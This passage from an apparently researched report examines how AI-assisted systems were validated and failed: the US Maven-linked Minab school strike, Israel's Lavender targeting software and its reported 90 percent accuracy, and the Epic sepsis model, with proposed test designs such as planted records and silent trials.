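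CNN reported in July that the software platform used to develop targets had repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify outdated intelligence. Three sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The senators objected in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, which would have left some time for checking.

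### The strike and the death toll

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 that Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab began phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and at 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds, while Just Security described three strikes. The Associated Press could not establish the number.

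A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

Reported death tolls differ. Two of the figures below are from Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), and the highest is from Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

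| Who counted | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, end of the first day | at least 108 | not given | Associated Press |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 | Associated Press |
| Press reports cited by senators | at least 175 | about 120 | U.S. Senate |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

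Airwars has the strongest evidence on the death toll because it identified 157 of the dead by name. It also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured. CNN reports that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, a total of 182, but the Associated Press gives 168 as the Iranian total for everyone killed, so the figure of 182 may rest on a misunderstanding.

### What became known, and when

Bloomberg found that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. The officer in charge of the full investigation submitted a report to Centcom in April. On 19 May Cooper conceded that the inquiry "correlated"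 the strike with an American missile, but President Trump said weeks later, "I don't think it was us."

In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It appears not to have been released since. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

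The military also left its usual battle damage assessment of the strike unfinished. The assessment has three stages, Cohen explains. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and staff completed them within a week. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage. One US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, while another source said the two could have run side by side. Cohen's sources also pointed to 2025, when a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's account of the damage; the DIA's director later lost his job.

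If the same missiles had hit the building at night, when it was empty, the first two stages alone might well have recorded a successful strike on a naval facility. The mistake was discovered quickly because so many children died in a place where their families could see what had happened. Other outdated records among the first 1,000 targets may have led to strikes on empty clinics or warehouses, and nobody outside the military can tell how many.

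### The dispute over Maven's part

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, not AI. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information, or had failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that software probably would not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. That is a fair point about what software could do, but it doesn't establish that anyone had set up Maven to make those checks.

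Bloomberg's September investigation found that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Some Centcom personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

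Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the false record, probably before Maven existed, and Maven could have recommended the site because the record described a naval facility. It is unclear from the published accounts whether "recommended" means that the software picked the site out of the database or ranked a target that staff had already chosen. In either case, a person had to approve the strike, as Petraeus noted, but that person may have relied on the same false record.

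Whether Maven led people to check less is still disputed. Defense One argued in March that the strike showed Maven moving targets through the process faster than people could validate them. Maven was also reportedly expected to catch stale intelligence, which suggests that people may have checked less because of it. This resembles automation bias, except that staff would have been relying on the absence of a warning instead of on the software's advice. But the analyst's note went unheeded in 2019, long before the rush, and coalition staff bombed the Razzo house in Mosul on bad intelligence without Maven. A slower process would have given people more chances to catch the error, but they might not have used them.

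### Which test could have caught it

An accuracy test on current images would probably have missed the problem. Even if Maven's models had correctly distinguished schools from naval buildings in 99 percent of recent satellite pictures, the test would not have covered a building that was classified from an old record and whose recent picture nobody ran through the model. If the test's labels had come from the target database, the correct answer, "school", would have been counted as an error.

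An audit of record age would have been cheaper and needed no AI. Staff could have sorted the target list by the date of the newest image behind each entry, oldest first. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old, so the site should have been near the top. An audit by date of last review, however, might have passed the school as up to date. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the Pentagon in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and each such review could have given the entry a new date without anyone correcting the entry itself.

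If CNN's account is right, commanders already had much of the information an audit would have produced. But an audit months earlier would have shown how much work the backlog required while there was still time to do it. If 400 of 1,000 targets had needed another review at two hours each, 20 analysts could have finished in a 40-hour week.

Testers could have directly tested what Centcom staff believed about Maven by planting outdated records in a copy of the target database that was cut off from live operations. Records of closed military bases that now house schools, offices or homes would be suitable, because the testers could visit the sites to confirm their present use. They would then run the usual process and count how many of the planted records the software or the staff caught.

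This test would need few records. A check that catches 10 percent of stale records has about a 4 percent chance of missing 30 independent ones in a row, so 30 straight misses would be good evidence that a check catches less than 10 percent. Likewise, 30 straight catches would suggest that it misses less than 10 percent. The planted records would have to resemble real ones, because a check that detects that a barracks has become a shopping centre may still miss a school that shares a compound with a working base.

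The broken path from the analyst's tool to the target database would have been even easier to find. A tester could have entered one correction in the tool and checked the database the next day. Each program might have passed its own tests, since the tool had stored the correction and the database had returned the record it held, but those tests could not have revealed that the correction never reached the database.

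An end-to-end rehearsal would have been the broadest test. Real staff would have taken a target list with planted errors from the database to the final orders, at the pace expected on the first day of a war. Scarlet Dragon already rehearses much of this sequence, but the published accounts describe practice targets that soldiers find and hit, not false entries in an old database. A rehearsal could have shown whether commanders stop for an alert when they have 1,000 targets to approve. It would have needed the staff and workload of February 2026, because a good result from a fully staffed exercise two years earlier might have been misleading. Even a realistic exercise cannot fully reproduce the pressure on a commander who has an order to attack.

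Of the four, planted records would have been the best way to test Maven itself, and the rehearsal the best way to test Centcom. Neither would necessarily have led anyone to the school in Minab, but they could have shown that entries like the school's were getting through, which would have been reason enough to check the whole list before using it.

### The checks that people assumed

Testers usually derive their tests from written requirements. If Maven had been required to flag any target whose newest image was more than two years old, they would have fed it old records and counted the flags. No such requirement has come to light, and Palantir's statement suggests that the company never took responsibility for this check. Without one, nobody would have written a test for it, so Maven could have passed verification and still let the Minab record through.

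Validation is meant to find such gaps but may miss them, because users asked to list their needs tend to name what they lack. Someone who believes that Maven already checks for stale records has no reason to request that check. Testers would have to ask a different question, such as who would notice if a given record were wrong. If the analysts named Maven, the commanders named the analysts and Palantir named the owners of the data, the testers would know that the check might not exist. They could then plant a wrong record to see whether it was caught.

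Several other safeguards had the same weakness. Vetting was optional. The Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites were out of date, and people at the Pentagon knew it, according to Wes Bryant, a former official at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Bryant told the Associated Press that updates to the lists stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the center's staff. Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts about a target and for reviewing it afterwards. The 2019 note evidently did not trigger an effective procedure.

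The civilian-harm staff were another possible check. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years set up teams to advise on the civilian environment around targets. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had since cut such staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that none of them reviewed the Minab site. Accounts of the cuts at Centcom differ. Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that the staff fell from 10 employees to 1, while The Economist, as cited by Hvylya, reported that the team had shrunk to a third of its former size. Cooper said that the nine who left were "integrated into other capacities" and that dozens if not hundreds of people work on the issue.

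The cuts removed people who might have caught the error but did not cause it. The false record went uncorrected for years before Hegseth took office, including a period when the civilian-harm program was growing. A ten-person team could hardly have examined 1,000 targets individually in the last days of February. It might have done more good by keeping the no-strike lists current, which takes months of routine work before a war.

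Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts. If he is right, restoring the civilian-harm offices would still leave a shortage of the analysts who keep the target records.

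### Changes since the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Palantir told Bloomberg that the new features can find inaccuracies "that human review missed". Centcom has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

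The changes give Maven much of the role that some Centcom staff had reportedly thought it already had. However, Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so the same stale record could mislead anyone who uses it through another program. The alerts that commanders bypassed in February also show that a flag is useful only if someone has to act on it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a flagged target is now blocked until an analyst clears it, or whether a commander can still bypass the warning.

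Neither the military nor Palantir appears to have published any test of the new features. A useful test would report how many planted outdated records the system catches and how many accurate records it flags by mistake. If it flagged 300 of 1,000 targets and only 15 of those were out of date, 95 percent of the flags would be false alarms, and staff might soon stop reading them. The test should also use sites that the developers have not seen. Palantir and Centcom made these changes with Minab in mind, so catching the Minab record again would be weak evidence that Maven can catch other outdated records.

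## Israel's Lavender system and its reported 90 percent accuracy

The Israeli military used software called Lavender in Gaza to find suspected members of armed groups. One accuracy figure for Lavender is public, whereas no error rate is public for the target list that included the Minab school. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that colleagues had checked several hundred of the people Lavender selected and judged it right about 90 percent of the time. They said the army then approved it for wide use. The Israeli military disputes much of this account. If the officers are right, the military relied partly on this small validation study to decide whose homes the air force would bomb.

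### A score for almost everyone

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone could raise a person's score.

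In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (June 2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak write that Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the software data on a few confirmed militants, and it scores everyone else by how statistically similar they are to those militants. This method needs no confirmed civilians, so the training data alone cannot show how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant, and someone has to check this separately.

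Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, officers built a case against each person they proposed to kill at home, and only senior commanders qualified. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank, and the list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. Lavender was at first only an aid, but about two weeks into the war, after the sample check, officers received approval to adopt its lists automatically. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

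From then on, the sources said, staff only had to check that a suspected junior militant was a man, since the armed wings have no women. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each check. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when the man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

A related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other objects as targets instead of people. The Washington Post reported 14 months into the war that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine generated 100 a day. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. No accuracy figure for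 the Gospel appears to be public.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says analysts may use both tools and describes how its rules limit reliance on them.

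| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people and marks those above a threshold | A regularly updated database with verified data |
| The people in it | About 37,000 suspected militants, marked for possible strikes | Not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack |
| Who identifies a target | In practice the software, for junior militants | Always an analyst, with approval from an authorized officer |
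| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 for each junior militant | An individual assessment for every strike |

The evidence that Lavender scored people is strong. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post about the scores. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the army's data science and AI center described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people made the final decisions.

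It is less certain how carefully people checked the results, and the level of care probably varied. The Washington Post's sources said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any such intelligence. The Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, far longer than 20 seconds.

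The accounts may conflict partly because hurried units did not follow the IDF's written rules. But Abraham's sources said the army itself authorized the shortcut, which the IDF's account rules out. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

The IDF also says that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are", but it gives no accuracy figure for either. The 90 percent figure therefore depends on the accounts of unnamed officers. The exact sample size, the instructions to the analysts and the raw results are not public.

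### What a sample of several hundred can show

Analysts checked a random sample of people Lavender had already selected, which was a reasonable way to start. The 90 percent was therefore an estimate of precision at the real base rate, and did not measure how many militants the system missed.

Suppose the analysts checked 400 people and confirmed 360. The usual 95 percent interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 90 percent plus or minus 2.9 points, or about 87 to 93 percent. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800.

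A sample of 4,000 would have narrowed the interval to about 89 to 91 percent. That would have been ten times the work for little benefit, because the interval only covers chance variation in who was sampled. It assumes that the analysts were right about every person they checked and that nothing relevant changed afterwards.

### When analysts are the reference standard

Lavender was scored against the judgment of the analysts, who did not know for certain who was a militant and probably relied on much of the same surveillance data as the software. Abraham's sources said that Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. An analyst reading the same call records could easily make the same mistakes.

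Suppose that only 320 of the 400 people checked were militants, and that the analysts confirmed all of them but also half of the 80 others. They would confirm 360 people and report 90 percent, although the true figure was 80 percent. Among 37,000 people, that would mean 7,400 wrongly marked instead of 3,700. The true figure would be well outside the interval of 87 to 93 percent, and checking more people in the same way would have made the army more confident in the wrong number.

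The reported accuracy could also be too low. If the analysts rejected every civilian but failed to recognise 5 percent of the real militants, a reported 90 percent would mean a true accuracy of about 95 percent. But shared mistakes seem the greater danger when analysts and software use the same evidence.

It is also unclear what the analysts were asked to confirm. Abraham writes that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", while one of his sources took the other 10 percent to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as correct under the first definition and as an error under the second. The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an organized armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities, a narrower category than people affiliated with Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the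 team had used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the analysts used the same loose definition, their check could not have exposed the problem.

One senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger can distort judgment, and software might do better, but this check could not have shown that because it counted every disagreement between Lavender and an analyst as Lavender's mistake. Testing the officer's belief would have required scoring both against a separate standard. The only comparison with people in the Washington Post's account was an internal audit, which found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

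### What changed after the check

Someone has to set a threshold to turn Lavender's scores into a list of targets. The officers said this threshold changed with the demand for targets. One said that on days when too few people had high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He added that with a broader definition of a militant, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

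Lowering the threshold adds people the software is less sure about, so precision will normally fall. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90 percent of them militants, and the army then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, only 60 percent of them militants. The longer list would contain 28,200 militants and 8,800 others, a precision of 76 percent. The public accounts do not give the threshold at the time of the check. If it was lower than the one officers used later, 90 percent would have understated the later list's precision. The estimate of 3,700 holds only if the sample came from a list like the one with 37,000 names.

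A correct identification could also become outdated before a strike. One source said that Gazans constantly changed phones during the war, gave them to a friend or a wife, or lost them. According to the senior officer, most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, who was then bombed at home with his family. Even if an analyst correctly confirmed that a phone's registered owner was a militant, a strike a week later could kill someone else who was carrying it. Members also leave armed groups. One soldier told the Washington Post that face-recognition matches seemed accurate, but that some soldiers worried nobody had confirmed the people were still active members.

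Later steps add errors to those already in Lavender's list. If 90 percent of the names were right and 90 percent of the phones were with the right person, and the two kinds of error were independent, only 81 percent of strikes would be aimed at a militant. Even then, he might not be in the house. *'NAZA'*, an article by Abraham and Szor (2026) about their documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, reports that in many cases the target turned out to have been absent. A check of the names alone would count such cases as correct.

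The check that led to Lavender's approval reportedly also led the army to drop most of the case-by-case review, in which officers could catch some of the software's errors. The check measured Lavender's precision before any such review. If the officers' account is right, the error rate of the whole process up to that point was therefore close to 10 percent at best. The 10 percent would be the share of leads that analysts still had to reject if the IDF's account is right.

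### What a wrong answer led to

Whether 90 percent accuracy is good enough depends on what a wrong mark leads to. A tool with 90 percent precision would be very useful if a mark only prompted an analyst to open a file, since each error would waste perhaps an hour of work. But if a wrong mark leads to the bombing of a family home, the strike could kill the man, his relatives and perhaps his neighbours, with no military gain.

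An officer who defended the practice argued that there is no time in war to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant did not justify the manpower. Delay can be dangerous, since militants who stay alive can go on fighting. But more review seems to have been possible. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock early in the war. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would have taken each soldier about 123 hours, or about ten 12-hour shifts, if they had done nothing else. They also had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, so the review would have slowed the bombing. Commanders have to decide whether such a delay is acceptable, and they cannot do so from an accuracy figure alone.

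The error rate is also a poor guide to the total harm. The officers said that the permitted number of civilian deaths for each junior militant fell to five for a time. Suppose, for illustration, that the air force struck 1,000 marked people and killed five bystanders each time. If 10 percent of the marks were wrong, 100 strikes would kill 600 civilians and no militants, and the other 900 would kill 4,500 bystanders along with their targets. Halving the error rate to 5 percent would reduce total civilian deaths from 5,100 to 5,050. Most of the deaths would come from the decision to bomb people at home and from the number of strikes. Ben Daniel similarly argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint" and that easier target production led to more attacks.

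### What a better study would have recorded

The army could have improved the check considerably with little delay. Before looking at any files, it would have recorded its definition of a militant, the score threshold, the date and the software version. Two analysts would then have judged each person separately, without seeing the score, and could have answered "uncertain". Including people from just below the threshold would have kept the analysts from assuming that everyone in the sample was a suspect, and would have shown whether the threshold was sensible. With 600 files and an hour per analyst for each, the work would have taken 20 analysts about 60 hours each.

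Two analysts could agree and both be wrong, because the same phone records could mislead them. To check their judgments, they would have needed evidence that the software had not used, such as any membership rolls that troops captured later. Such rolls can be out of date, though, and leave out recent recruits.

The study should also have counted each kind of mistake separately, because a wrong name, a civilian job mistaken for a military one, a phone in someone else's hands and an empty house have different remedies. The army would have had to record which recommendations came from software to trace these mistakes after a strike. Former officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from those by people.

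Finally, before they saw the result, commanders would have had to set the highest error rate they would accept, with separate limits for opening a file and for bombing a house. They would also have had to repeat the check whenever someone moved the threshold, and regularly in between. A new random sample of 100 people each week would almost always have been enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 75 percent, as long as the analysts could recognise the mistakes.

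## Sepsis prediction in hospitals: testing at new sites and with the output hidden

Hospitals also use software that scores people, and researchers have published far more about its errors than anyone has about Lavender's. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before independent researchers had tested it. In sepsis, the body's severe response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and patients do better if doctors treat it early.

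Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

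### A test at an outside hospital

External validation means testing a model on patients from a place that did not supply its training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model this way, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had given hospitals a figure of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

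Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It therefore raised alerts in about 6,900 stays, and 843 of these, or 12 percent, involved sepsis. At most 7 percent of the sepsis patients were caught by the model but missed by a clinician.

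Part of the gap between the two AUC figures arises because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients. The check on Lavender had a similar weakness, because it was unclear who counted as a militant.

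The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Its AUC has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The lowest figure comes from a stricter scoring method, which exposed a fault that ordinary external validation can miss.

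### When the model follows the doctors

Doctors often act on a suspicion of sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria. They may order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation. The Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could mean only that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers scored the model three times and discarded more of the later predictions each time.

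| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5 percent of all patients had sepsis, so before doctors began to act, the model's alerts were no more reliable than alerts on patients picked at random. Researchers call this problem label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

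Much of the fall seems to come from the task getting harder rather than from leakage, because early in a stay the record contains less information for any model to use. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third ways of scoring, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

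A targeting system could look accurate for the same reason the Epic model did. Its inputs might include how long drones have watched a building and how often analysts have opened its file. Both numbers rise once analysts suspect the building, whatever is inside. In a test on 100 confirmed military sites, 80 of which analysts had already suspected, the system might flag 76 of the 80 but only 2 of the other 20. Its recall would be 78 percent overall, but 10 percent for the sites where analysts needed help. To discover this, testers would have to record when analysts first took an interest in each site and count only the scores the system gave before then.

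Leakage could also reinforce a mistake. If an analyst wrongly suspects a house and asks for more drone time, the house's score will rise, and a commander may take the higher score as independent support for the suspicion. It is not publicly known whether Maven or Lavender uses such inputs.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version applied the same fixed weights at every hospital. The new one is trained on each hospital's own records and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

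*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis, so it depended much less on clinicians' suspicion.

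The results still varied between sites. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital would have needed to send alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could have waited for a score of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent. Even with a suitable threshold at each site, between 74 and 87 percent of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

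The reference standard was still imperfect. It counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated would not appear as a miss. It may also have dated sepsis too late. In a survey of 153 clinicians in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, participants would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

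The alerts were also live during the test, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions with the output hidden, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

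### Medicine's sequence of tests

A hidden test is easier to arrange before anyone depends on the software, and researchers who plan the testing of medical AI usually place it there. One such plan appears in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), which is about choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat. Its main stages, apart from a randomised trial before wide use, are these:

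| Stage | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test on past records | Whether the model works on familiar data |
| Test at an outside site | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients or habits |
| Silent trial | Whether it works on live data, before it can affect anyone's care |
| Supervised early use | How clinicians respond, including automation bias |
| Wide use with monitoring | Loss of performance over time, and rare harms |

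The cheapest and safest tests come first, and the model's mistakes can affect patients only in the later stages. Many hospitals skipped the middle of this sequence with the first Epic model. Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

### What silent trials find

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data while its output stays hidden from the people who make decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, which tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. When it ran silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUC fell to 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

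The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, which gave the model slightly different input. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They had found this fix by studying the same patients, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where its AUC was 0.91.

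The random fifth could not have revealed the problem because it came from the same collection of files as the training images. A military detector could fail in the same way after a change of camera or video compression, even if its test dataset contained the right kinds of vehicle and terrain.

Other hospitals have used the method on a larger scale. For 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, London's Great Ormond Street Hospital hid a model's predictions of how long children would stay, then compared them with the actual stays (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, 2026). A team in Britain's National Health Service first ran chest X-ray software with its results hidden from radiologists, and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected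 chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026).

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that researchers run silent trials in different ways and that there is little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models afterwards. An armed force could copy the basic design, but medicine has no agreed standard yet for how long a trial should last or what result a model must achieve.

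### The 2026 FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from this regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on them.

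Critics said the FDA's 2022 interpretation of these criteria imposed conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced that interpretation in January 2026. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software in the same week that it first released the new guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

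Sepsis alarms still count as medical devices because they support time-critical decisions, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They write that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. For software that qualifies for the exemption from device status, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and validation results, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. The guidance is not binding.

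By the FDA's reasoning, a person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person has no time to examine the recommendation. The 20-second checks that one Israeli officer described for Lavender would be an example. The FDA has no authority over targeting software, but armed forces could apply the same principle by requiring stronger evidence before fielding systems whose users will have less time to check the output.

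### Silent trials on live military feeds

An armed force could run a silent trial by connecting a detector to live drone video in a new region and storing its flags where the targeting staff cannot see them, while analysts work as usual. If the detector flagged almost everything, as the Toronto model did, testers would notice within hours, without knowing what any building was. Such a trial could have revealed how badly Maven's models worked in Ukraine before anyone relied on them. It would also show how often the software flagged something before the analysts did, the comparison that exposed the weakness of the first Epic model.

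The testers would need a rule for when to reveal the hidden output. If it pointed to an ambush, or to a school on the next day's target list, they should pass the warning on. Someone outside the targeting staff could review urgent flags and record each one they passed on, so that testers could exclude those cases from the score. After the silent trial, testers would still need a period of supervised use to see whether analysts checked the flags or simply accepted them.

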